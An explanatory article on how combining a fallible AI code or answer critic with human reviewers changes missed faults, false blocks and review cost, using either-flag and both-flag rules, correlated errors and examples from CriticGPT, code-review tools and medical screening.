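# When an Error-Prone AI Critic Makes Human Review More or Less Reliable

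## What is an AI critic, and what would it mean for review to become more reliable?

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work, such as a change to a program or an answer from another model, and reports possible faults in it. Its report is called a critique, and the person who judges whether the work is acceptable is called the reviewer. Critics miss real faults and report nonexistent ones, so adding a critic can improve or worsen the final judgement.

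AI critics are used mainly in software teams and AI companies. In software teams, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. In AI companies, paid raters compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model towards the answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human review has become the bottleneck in both. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year, and customers reported that reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap between code output and review at OpenAI. Raters struggle more with difficulty than with volume. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with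 GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT grows more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a short critique that illustrates what a critic produces. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converted the requested path to an absolute one, then used `startswith()` to test whether it began with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, commented on that line that the check was insecure because a user could get round it with a symbolic link (a file entry that points somewhere else) or a directory with a similar name. The problem with similar names is obvious once someone has pointed it out, since `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` begins with "/safedir" but lies outside the directory.

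The same fault appeared in real software in 2025, in the file server that accompanies the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. NIST's *CVE-2025-53110* records the prefix error with a severity score of 7.3, "high", and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records the related vulnerability through symbolic links. CriticGPT's comment was right about both risks, but the first replacement it named, `os.path.commonpath()`, does not resolve symbolic links. It stops only the similar-name trick, by comparing paths directory by directory.

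Critiques often contain several comments of mixed quality. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that identifies one serious bug and makes one false claim is better than one that makes two true but trivial complaints. Their raters therefore scored separately whether a critique was comprehensive, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Calculating the reliability of review requires a coarser unit, the whole item. A flag is a report, from the reviewer or the critic, that something is wrong with the item. A flag on a faulty item therefore counts as correct even if the stated reason is wrong.

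### Counting flags

Suppose 1,000 items arrive for review and 100 are faulty. A reviewer working alone flags 60 of the faulty items and 45 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 60 (caught) | 40 (missed) | 100 |
| Sound items | 45 (false flags) | 855 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are faulty before review, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the critic flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Medical statisticians call this sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the critic flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. It equals one minus what medical statisticians call specificity. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 out of 105,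 or about 57%.

Precision and the detection rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were faulty, this same reviewer would catch 6 and wrongly flag about 50, so precision would be roughly 11%. If 500 were faulty, precision would be 92%.

The share of accepted work that is correct also depends on the base rate. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models judge 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. The largest model, Opus, at its high effort setting, rejected 30 of 55 wrong patches and 2 of 35 correct ones. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, the paper's estimate for Django, then 91.2% of the patches this critic accepts are correct, compared with 83.3% without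 review. If half are wrong, the figure drops to 67.5%. In both cases the critic accepts 45% of the wrong patches, which a team would be unlikely to guess from the 91.2% figure alone.

All these rates depend on knowing which items are faulty. Shen and colleagues called a patch wrong if it passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a stricter set. They then rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Even then, a Claude model they used as an annotator judged that, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original bug report did not require the behaviour the failing test checked. Some of the critic's apparent misses may therefore have been correct acceptances.

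### What "more reliable" can mean

The reviewer in the table is right about 915 of 1,000 items, an accuracy of 91.5%. Someone who passed every item without reading it would score 90%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when faults are rare. It also gives missing a fault the same weight as blocking a sound item, though the two are seldom equally bad.

A team that wants "more reliable" review might want fewer misses, fewer good items held up, the lowest total cost, or the same quality in less time. These goals conflict. For example, flagging all 1,000 items would eliminate misses but hold up 900 good items.

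Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observed a divergence of this kind. Panels of three raters judged, among other things, whether detailed plans for an AI agent's actions were safe. Unaided panels were right about 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With a model that offered candidate answers and short rationales, the figure was 81.2%. With a model that split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, it was 84.9%. Accuracy on the safe plans rose in both cases. So the aided panels missed more dangerous plans and raised fewer false alarms, and whether that counts as an improvement depends on what a missed dangerous plan costs. (Neither kind of help was a critique in the strict sense, and the comparison is observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference.)

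One way to put the goals on a single scale is to price them:

total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false blocks × cost of a false block) + cost of review time

A false block is a sound item that the whole process stops. It differs from a false flag because, under some arrangements, a false flag from one party doesn't stop the item. When the reviewer works alone, the two counts are the same, at 45.

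An invented example shows how the terms interact. A false block takes up one hour of work, and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each item. A change of procedure would cut misses from 40 to 25, double false blocks to 90, and add two minutes per item.

| | Misses | False blocks | Review time | Total if a miss costs 5 hours | Total if a miss costs 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 40 | 45 | 167 hours | 412 hours | 1,012 hours |
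| Changed procedure | 25 | 90 | 200 hours | 415 hours | 790 hours |

At 5 hours per miss, the new procedure is very slightly worse because of the extra reading time. On errors alone, it would have saved 30 hours. At 20 hours per miss, it is clearly better. It breaks even at about 5.2 hours per miss. The critic and the reviewer are the same in the last two columns.

Trębacz and colleagues use a related expression for a single comment from a critic: the probability that the comment is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of a person checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. This is a sensible test of whether to show a comment, but it cannot replace the total because it has no term for faults the critic failed to report. For the code reviewer that OpenAI's developers use, the team deliberately gave up some recall to gain precision, reasoning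 that people bypass a noisy tool. For automated checks during the training of code-writing models, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms.

Published figures about critics often measure something other than the reliability of review. After Anthropic introduced its own critic, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The rise in comments doesn't measure the share of faults caught, because nobody knows how many faults both the critic and the engineers missed. The 1% figure also understates the error rate if engineers sometimes ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

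### Ways to combine a reviewer and a critic

Under the either-flag rule, an item stops if either the reviewer or the critic flags it. Teams can build this with existing products. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a critic that neither approves nor blocks changes by default, but a team can set its own automated checks to block any change in which the critic reports a serious finding. If a person must also approve the change, either party can stop it.

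The both-flag rule stops an item only if reviewer and critic both flag it, so approval from either is enough. GitHub, the code-hosting site, made something close to this possible in September 2026. Its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may let an approval from Copilot, the site's AI assistant, count towards the approvals a change needs. The option is off by default. In a repository that requires only one approval, Copilot's could be enough to release the change, perhaps without a human reading it.

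Medicine has long combined tests in these two ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls a rule "OR" or "believe the positive" if either positive result is enough, and "AND" or "believe the negative" if both results must be positive. These labels refer to positive results, which correspond to flags. Programmers tend to think in approvals, which swaps the labels, so the either-flag rule is OR on flags but AND on approvals.

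A critic can also filter which items the reviewer sees. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and asked people to look again only where the critique reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the second look substantially lowered the rating. Filtering saves a great deal of reading, but reviewers don't see the items the critic passes, so any errors in them go uncaught at that stage.

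In the advisory arrangement, the reviewer reads the critique and then decides alone. Code critics are ordinarily used this way. GitHub's Copilot, for example, leaves comments by default without approving or requesting changes. CriticGPT's contractors also worked this way, starting from answer forms pre-filled with the model's comments. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added new ones.

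If the reviewer judges each item without seeing the critique, as under the either-flag and both-flag rules, the 60 caught items and 45 false flags in the table stay the same, and one can calculate the combined result from the two sets of flags. Under the advisory arrangement, the reviewer reads the critique before judging, so those counts may no longer hold. A good comment may lead the reviewer to a fault they would have missed, while an invented one may mislead them. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a critic's hallucinated problems.

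### Why the critic's accuracy does not settle the question

Suppose the reviewer catches 60 of the 100 faulty items, and two critics each flag 70 of them. The critics also have the same false-flag rate, so they would score the same when tested alone. The first critic catches all 40 faults that the reviewer misses, plus 30 that the reviewer also catches. The second catches the same 60 as the reviewer and only 10 others. Under the either-flag rule, no faults are missed with the first critic, but 30 are missed with the second.

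A rater who is less accurate overall can still make the combined result more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, while the majority vote of the human raters was 71.3% accurate. Using the human vote for just those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

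*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's when some of the evidence is common to both. If she allows correctly for the overlap and gives the AI its due weight, the pair is never less accurate than the better of the two. If she treats the shared evidence as independent confirmation, she counts it twice, and when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make her less accurate. Trusting the AI too little can also reduce accuracy. In the data used to fit the model, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI systems. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and those who worked with the stronger system, GPT-4o, were less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

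## Does it help more if either flag stops the work, or if both must agree?

A team can have the reviewer and the critic judge each item separately and combine their flags with a fixed rule, so the reviewer doesn't have to weigh the critic's evidence. The better rule depends on how many errors each one adds or removes, and on how serious those errors are.

### Two names for one rule

The either-flag rule combines flags with OR, which is the same as combining approvals with AND, so one flag stops the item. Under the opposite rule, the both-flag rule, a single approval releases it.

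| | Either-flag rule | Both-flag rule |
|---|---|---|
| The item stops if | at least one flags it | both flag it |
| The item passes if | both approve it | at least one approves it |
| Name in medicine | OR, "believe the positive" | AND, "believe the negative" |
| Name in economics | hierarchy | polyarchy |

Someone who mixes up the labels might read that AND testing reduces false alarms, require two approvals, and get more false alarms.

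The economists' names, hierarchy and polyarchy, come from Sah and Stiglitz (1986), *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves, and a higher bureau must also approve them. In a polyarchy, two firms choose independently, so a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead at the other. Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 draft of the paper also addresses the naming problem, noting that a polyarchy in which one acceptance is enough gives the same results as a hierarchy in which a project goes ahead unless both levels veto it.

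When a critic passes only flagged items to the reviewer, it may look like an additional check, but it creates a both-flag rule because an item stops only if the critic flags it and the reviewer agrees. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the equivalent arrangement in breast screening the same way. It uses the term "believe the negative" for a process in which no radiologist looks at a scan after an AI system clears it.

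### What each rule catches and blocks

R is the reviewer's detection rate and r is the reviewer's false-flag rate; C and c are the same rates for the critic. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the critic is equally likely to miss a faulty item whether or not the reviewer misses it, and equally likely to flag a sound item whether or not the reviewer flags it.

Under the either-flag rule, an item gets through only if neither the reviewer nor the critic flags it. For a faulty item, this happens with probability (1 − R) × (1 − C). Under the both-flag rule, an item is stopped only if both flag it, so the probability of stopping it is the product of their flag rates.

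| | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either-flag rule | 1 − (1 − R)(1 − C) | 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c) |
| Both-flag rule | R × C | r × c |

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024) derive the same formulas for pairs of medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. The either-flag rule catches at least as many faults as the judge that catches more, but it also blocks at least as many sound items as the judge that blocks more. The both-flag rule blocks no more sound items than the judge that blocks fewer, but it also catches no more faults than the judge that catches fewer. Neither rule can therefore reduce both missed faults and wrongly blocked items compared with either judge alone.

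The reviewer in the running example catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Now add a critic that catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of sound items. With 100 faulty items and 900 sound ones, their flags fall out like this:

| | Faulty items | Sound items | Sound items per faulty item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 42 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Only the reviewer flags | 18 | 36 | 2 |
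| Only the critic flags | 28 | 171 | 6.1 |
| Neither flags | 12 | 684 | 57 |

The either-flag rule stops the top three groups, and the both-flag rule stops only the top one.

| | Faults caught | Faults missed | False blocks | Share of stopped items that are faulty | Share of released items that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 40 | 45 | 57% | 95.5% |
| Critic alone | 70 | 30 | 180 | 28% | 96.0% |
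| Either-flag rule | 88 | 12 | 216 | 29% | 98.3% |
| Both-flag rule | 42 | 58 | 9 | 82% | 93.9% |

The last two columns follow a pattern that Marshall studied in *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports that "believe the positive" usually makes a positive result less trustworthy and a negative result more trustworthy, while "believe the negative" does the reverse. Exceptions can occur when the two tests are highly correlated, and more strongly correlated in one group of patients than in the other.

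The 82% is higher than the figure for either flag on its own (57% for the reviewer's and 28% for the critic's) because the two rarely flag the same sound item. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A genetic trait occurs in 1% of newborns. Of the babies who test positive on one test, 70% have the trait, and on a second, independent test the figure is 20%. A baby who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait. In the paper's surveys, people tended to use rules of thumb that give answers between 14% and 76%, such as averaging the two figures or taking the higher one. A manager who guesses this way will underestimate the chance that an item is faulty when both the reviewer and the critic have flagged it.

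Such precision can hide many misses. In the example, the both-flag rule's flags are by far the most trustworthy, but the rule misses 18 more faulty items than the reviewer does alone.

Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, cites two limits from the statistician Margaret Pepe that hold even without independence. The false-flag rate under "believe the positive" (the either-flag rule) can't exceed the sum of the two separate false-flag rates. The detection rate under "believe the negative" (the both-flag rule) can't fall below the sum of the two separate detection rates minus one. In the example, the either-flag rule can cause at most 225 false blocks, barely more than the 216 calculated above. The both-flag rule could catch as few as 30 faults, well below 42, so its benefit depends much more on how the errors overlap.

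### When each rule is worth its errors

Broemeling uses invented data to compare two rules for combining two lung cancer scans. "Believe the positive", which counts a result as positive if either scan is positive, finds about 92% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 58%. "Believe the negative", which requires both scans to be positive, finds 37% with a false-positive rate of 9%. Broemeling leaves the choice between them to the user's preference, but deciding how much weight to give each kind of error can settle it.

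Compared with the reviewer alone, the either-flag rule catches 28 more faulty items and blocks 171 more sound ones. It is better if a miss is more than 171/28, or about 6.1, times as bad as a false block. The both-flag rule lets through 36 more sound items and 18 more faulty ones than the reviewer alone, so it is better if a miss is less than 36/18, or 2, times as bad as a false block. These ratios are the ones in the last column of the table of flags, because each rule change affects only one group of items. Stopping a group is worthwhile when one miss is worse than blocking as many sound items as the group has per faulty item.

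| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Release everything |
| 0.2 to 2 | Both-flag rule |
| 2 to 6.1 | Reviewer alone |
| 6.1 to 57 | Either-flag rule |
| Above 57 | Stop everything |

When catching a fault is worth between 2 and 6.1 false blocks, the team does best by ignoring the critic's flags, even though the critic catches more faults than the reviewer. The either-flag rule overtakes the both-flag rule at 4.5 (207 extra false blocks for 46 extra catches), but the reviewer alone beats both at that point, so comparing only the two combined rules would miss the best option. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar result in medicine by Hershey and others, who found that adding a test makes the whole sequence worse for some combinations of accuracy, prevalence and costs.

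Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, derive their condition from split decisions. Either structure accepts a project that both judges like and rejects one that both dislike, so the choice between structures matters only when the judges disagree. If projects with a split decision are worth accepting on average, one approval should be enough, and otherwise both should be required. In their basic model the two judges are equally accurate, so it makes no difference which of them objected. A reviewer and a critic usually differ in accuracy. In the example, an item that only the reviewer flags is more than twice as likely to be faulty as one that only the critic flags (33% against 14%), so for some range of costs the best policy is to act on the reviewer's objections and ignore the critic's.

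### How the base rate moves the break-even points

The general conditions use b for the base rate. The either-flag rule beats the reviewer alone if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false block > (1 − b)/b × c(1 − r) / [C(1 − R)]

and the both-flag rule beats the reviewer alone if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false block < (1 − b)/b × r(1 − c) / [R(1 − C)]

The base rate b affects both break-even points only through (1 − b)/b, the number of sound items per faulty item. When faults become rarer, both points rise by the same factor.

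| Base rate | Both-flag rule pays if a miss costs less than | Either-flag rule pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 false blocks | 67 false blocks |
| 10% | 2 | 6.1 |
| 16.7% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

At a base rate of 1%, the either-flag rule would catch about 3 more of the 10 faulty items in every 1,000 and block another 188 sound ones. At 16.7%, the share of wrong patches that Shen and colleagues estimated for Django, the rule is justified if a miss is at least 3.4 times as bad as a false block. So a team could reasonably give the same critic a veto over patches from an unreliable coding agent but not over patches from experienced colleagues. If the coding agent improves, the team should reconsider the veto, even if the critic hasn't changed.

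The formulas also show which of the critic's abilities matters under each rule. The either-flag rule depends on c/C, how often the critic flags sound items relative to faulty ones. If this critic's false-flag rate fell from 20% to 10%, the rule would be worthwhile once a miss was about 3.1 times as bad as a false block, half the current threshold. The both-flag rule depends on (1 − c)/(1 − C), which measures how trustworthy the critic's approvals are. If its detection rate rose from 70% to 80%, the rule would be worthwhile until a miss was 3 times as bad as a false block, instead of 2. A developer who wants a critic to approve changes on its own should therefore worry most about its misses.

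### Reading time can change the answer

The calculation so far leaves out the reviewer's time. If the critic goes first, the reviewer can skip every item that the critic's result already decides. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in series this way gives the same detection and false-flag rates as running both tests on every item, with fewer tests.

The critic flags 70 faulty items and 180 sound ones, or 250 of the 1,000. Under the both-flag rule, the reviewer needs to read only those 250. Under the either-flag rule, the critic's flag has already stopped those 250, so the reviewer reads the other 750. At ten minutes per item, as in the earlier example, reading takes 42 hours under the both-flag rule and 125 under the either-flag rule, compared with 167 for the reviewer alone.

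If a false block loses one hour, the both-flag rule now does better than the reviewer alone until a miss loses 8.9 hours, up from 2. The either-flag rule does better than the reviewer alone from 4.6 hours, down from 6.1. Ignoring the critic is therefore no longer the best choice in any range. The both-flag rule loses the least time up to about 6.3 hours per miss, and the either-flag rule does above that, until misses lose so much time that stopping everything is better.

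Filtering is often attractive because it saves reading time, but all of that saving comes from leaving 750 items unread, 30 of which are faulty. A team that adopts a filter to save time should estimate realistically how much harm those faults would do, including the ones that nobody would have a chance to notice.

### Error rates can change with the rule

The formulas hold each party's error rates fixed when the rule changes, but the reviewer's may shift because the rule also changes which items the reviewer sees. In the example, 28% of items are faulty when the reviewer sees only those the critic flagged, as when both must agree, compared with 10% without the critic. If the critic has already stopped everything it flagged, as under the either-flag rule, only 4% of the remaining items are faulty. A reviewer who notices may become stricter in the first case and more relaxed in the second.

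The 1985 draft by Sah and Stiglitz includes a model of this kind of adjustment. Each decision maker sees a noisy estimate of a project's value and accepts the project if the estimate exceeds a cut-off. When one acceptance is enough, decision makers set a higher cut-off, because nobody will recheck what they accept and another firm has already rejected some of the projects they see. When two acceptances are needed, they can set a lower cut-off.

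This adjustment can reverse the ranking of the two structures. With fixed error rates, a poorer mix of projects favours requiring both approvals. But in a worked example where the cut-offs adjust and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, requiring only one approval earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good. The example depends on a particular distribution of errors, and its decision makers are firms and bureaus that set their cut-offs to maximise profit, so it doesn't predict how code reviewers behave. It still gives a reason to tune a critic for the rule it will work under. If one approval releases an item, the critic should flag more readily than it would if its flag alone could stop the item.

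Piccione and Rubinstein show how such reasoning can fail in a jury of two. The defendant has a 10% chance of being guilty, each juror receives independent evidence that is wrong 10% of the time, and conviction needs both votes, as in a both-flag rule. If each juror votes according to the evidence, the jury convicts 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. A juror who has seen evidence of guilt should reason that the vote matters only if the other juror has also seen such evidence, in which case the probability of guilt is 90%. A juror who instead averages the two pieces of evidence arrives at 50%, which is too low to convict by the example's standard, so such jurors always acquit.

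### A false comment and a false veto

The 20% false-flag rate applies to whole items, but a critic usually produces separate comments. If the reviewer treats them as suggestions, the reviewer loses only the time it takes to dismiss a false comment and can still use the others. But if any comment can stop the item, one false comment is enough, and the chance of getting one grows with the number of things the critic checks.

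Suppose the critic runs five separate checks, for example for security, error handling and performance, and each raises a false comment on 10% of sound items. If the checks err independently, a sound item passes all five 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the veto wrongly stops about 41% of sound items. With ten such checks it would stop 65%, and with twenty, 88%. To keep the share wrongly stopped at 20% with five checks, each could raise a false comment on only about 4.4% of sound items.

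The veto would stop less sound work if the checks' errors overlapped. If all five checks always wrongly flagged the same items, it would stop only 10%. Pepe's limit extends to more than two tests, so the veto can't stop more than 50% of sound work (five times 10%), however the errors overlap.

When treated as suggestions, the same five checks produce an average of one false comment for every two sound items, which reviewers may find tolerable. A team that requires a fix for every suggestion may be surprised by how much work it holds up, even though the checks are no less accurate. The team can reduce these delays by letting only serious findings block a change, an option Anthropic's code reviewer allows.

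The critic's accuracy on individual comments differs from its accuracy on whole items for faulty work too. Suppose an item has three faults and the critic has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one fault 87.5% of the time, so a veto usually stops the item, but it will find all three only 12.5% of the time. A critic can therefore be good at stopping faulty items and poor at listing what needs fixing. If the author fixes only the reported faults and the item then goes out without another review, the high detection rate for whole items overstates how well the critic protects against faults.

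### Letting the reviewer rule on the critic's flags

A team can avoid automatic vetoes by giving the critic's flags to the reviewer to uphold or dismiss. Suppose the reviewer first judges every item without seeing the critique, and then takes a second look at items that only the critic flagged. The reviewer's own flags stand. Let u be the share of these flags on faulty items that the reviewer upholds, and v the share on sound items. Then:

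detection rate = R + (1 − R) × C × u

false-flag rate = r + (1 − r) × c × v

A reviewer who upholds all of the critic's flags is applying the either-flag rule, while one who dismisses them all gets the same result as reviewing alone.

In the example, the critic flags 28 faulty items and 171 sound ones that the reviewer did not, so the reviewer must look again at 199 items. Suppose the reviewer upholds 80% of the flags on faulty items and 20% of those on sound items (both percentages are invented). That would add about 22 catches and 34 false blocks.

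| | Faults caught | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 45 |
| Reviewer rules on the critic's flags | 82 | 79 |
| Either-flag rule | 88 | 216 |

If we count only errors, this beats the reviewer working alone when a miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false block. For the automatic veto, the threshold is 6.1 times. The veto is still better than this if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses five or six correct flags. If each second look takes five minutes and a false block wastes an hour, a miss must waste more than about 2.3 hours, instead of 1.5, for this to beat the reviewer working alone.

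Leaving time aside, the break-even cost is 6.1 × v/u, so it depends on how much more often the reviewer upholds correct flags than false ones. A reviewer who upholds half of each gets half of the extra catches and half of the extra false blocks. The break-even point is then the same as for the automatic veto, but the reviewer's 199 decisions took time. The assumed 80% may also be optimistic, since the reviewer has already missed all 28 of these faults once. Experiments are needed to determine whether reading a critique helps people see what they overlooked or leads them to accept faults that aren't there.

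### Using several critics

With more than two judges, a team can combine the two rules and reduce both kinds of error. Sah and Stiglitz show that if fallible judges do better than chance and err independently, enough of them in the right arrangement can make decisions as close to perfect as one likes. The only limit is the resources needed for so many judgements.

Four critics, each as accurate as the one above, can work in two pairs. A pair approves an item only if both members do, and the item passes if at least one pair approves it. A single critic approves 80% of sound items and 30% of faulty ones. A pair approves 64% of sound items and 9% of faulty ones, and at least one of the two pairs approves 87% and 17%. Compared with a single critic, the four together wrongly flag fewer sound items (13% rather than 20%) and miss fewer faulty ones (17% rather than 30%).

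The calculation treats the four critics as independent. Four runs of the same model would probably miss many of the same faults, so much of the gain would disappear.

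## What if the critic and the reviewer miss the same faults?

The formulas so far assume that the critic is as likely to find a fault the reviewer missed as one the reviewer caught. This is rarely true in practice, because some faults are hard for almost anyone to see. A critic that finds mainly the easy faults adds little to a reviewer who already finds them.

### The detection rate that counts

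Without that assumption, the either-flag rule catches everything the reviewer flags plus everything the critic flags, minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. R and C are still the detection rates of the reviewer and the critic, and B is the probability that both flag a faulty item:

either-flag detection rate = R + C − B

If the errors are independent, B equals R × C. The difference between the real B and R × C is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to catch the same faults. Substituting it gives:

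either-flag detection rate = 1 − (1 − R)(1 − C) − covariance

both-flag detection rate = R × C + covariance

Overlap reduces the number of faults caught under one rule by as much as it increases the number caught under the other. In the running example, the reviewer catches 60 of 100 faults and the critic catches 70. Suppose the reviewer also catches 55 of the critic's 70.

| | Critic finds, of the reviewer's 60 catches | Critic finds, of the reviewer's 40 misses | Faults the pair catches |
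|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 42 | 28 | 88 |
| Overlapping errors | 55 | 15 | 75 |

The covariance is 0.55 − 0.42 = 0.13, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The critic detects 70% of all faults in both rows, but its detection rate on the faults the reviewer missed falls from 70% to 37.5% (15 of 40). A team needs to know the critic's rate on those missed faults before it adopts the either-flag rule.

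If the critic's flags on sound items stay the same, blocking an item when either the critic or the reviewer flags it still causes 171 extra false blocks, but now adds only 15 catches instead of 28. This rule beats the reviewer alone only if a miss is more than 11.4 times as bad as a false block, up from 6.1. Blocking only when both flag an item now loses 5 of the reviewer's catches instead of 18, so it beats the reviewer alone if a miss is less than 7.2 times as bad as a false block, up from 2.

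The reviewer and the critic can miss the same faults even if neither influences the other and they have nothing in common. Suppose half the faults are easy, and the reviewer catches 90% of them and the critic 95%. The other half are hard, and the reviewer catches 30% and the critic 45%. Their overall rates are still 60% and 70%, and their errors are independent within each half. But together they catch only about 80 of every 100 faults, because nearly all the faults the reviewer misses are hard ones, which the critic often misses too. With any realistic mix of easy and hard faults, the independence formula will therefore overestimate how many faults the either-flag rule catches, unless the critic is good at catching the faults the reviewer finds hard.

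### Agreement on faulty items and agreement on sound ones

The same argument applies to false flags. If the reviewer and the critic tend to flag the same sound items, the either-flag rule blocks fewer of them and the both-flag rule blocks more. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 45 sound items and the critic also flags 27 of them, where chance would give 9.

| | Either-flag rule: caught / false blocks | Both-flag rule: caught / false blocks |
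|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 88 / 216 | 42 / 9 |
| Extra agreement on faulty items | 75 / 216 | 55 / 9 |
| Extra agreement on sound items | 88 / 198 | 42 / 27 |

Mastrianni and colleagues prove a more general version for breast screening, where an AI system works at a fixed threshold and a radiologist can be more or less strict. They plot the pair's detection rate against its false-positive rate at each level of strictness and measure the area under the curve. Under the both-flag rule, the area grows when the two agree more on scans with cancer and shrinks when they agree more on healthy scans, because correct and false flags count only when they coincide. The reverse holds under the either-flag rule, because one flag is enough, so a second correct flag on the same scan adds nothing and a second false flag does no further damage.

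Their three sets of mammograms all have more agreement on cancers than on healthy scans:

| Mammograms | Correlation on healthy scans | Correlation on scans with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED (Atlanta) | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| CSAW-CC (Stockholm) | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Radboud (Netherlands) | 0.29 | 0.45 |

When the critic and the reviewer miss the same faults, the both-flag rule catches more faults than the independence formula predicts, and the either-flag rule catches fewer. At one setting in the Atlanta data, the radiologists flagged 76% of the cancerous images and the AI flagged 72%. Both flagged 62%, compared with the 55% expected under independence. The AI therefore caught only about 43% of the cancers the radiologists missed. An either-flag rule would have caught 86% of the cancers, compared with the 93% expected under independence.

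Using the Stockholm data, the researchers simulated letting the AI clear about half of the healthy scans without a radiologist. Depending on breast density, the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, and the share of cancers detected fell by at most 0.2 points. The researchers assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining scans exactly as before, which they consider unlikely. The results also depend on a strong AI system, and the one in Stockholm outperformed the radiologists.

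### Bugs that human reviewers missed

Testing how well a critic catches what reviewers miss requires faults that a reviewer overlooked and someone found later. Software projects keep records of such faults, which Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used to build CRBugBench, a test with 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged into the shared code. In the other half, the bug was merged, and someone reported and fixed it later. The researchers traced each of these missed bugs to the change that introduced it by finding the change that last touched the repaired lines, then used a model to remove wrong links. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were valid.

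The AI critic gets the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug, and lists its findings in order of severity. Three other models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten models tested, included in its top five findings 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Together, its findings and the human ones cover 82.1% of the bugs, compared with about 86% if their errors had been independent.

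The critic and the reviewers miss some of the same bugs, but far fewer than in the invented example above. This critic would have found 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers missed. That figure is more useful than the combined detection rate of 82.1%, which depends on reviewers catching 50% of bugs. The researchers set that 50% by choosing 500 tasks where reviewers had caught the bug and 500 where they had missed it. If reviewers caught 70% of bugs, the same critic would raise the combined rate to 89%, and if they caught 30%, to 75%.

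Even the 64.2% is probably too high for all the bugs that reviewers miss, because the benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has ever found, and those are likely to be harder. The benchmark also doesn't score false flags. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per task, and a finding that didn't match the known bug could be a real fault or an invented one. No reviewer read the critiques, so the pooled figure is calculated as if people would have accepted every correct finding.

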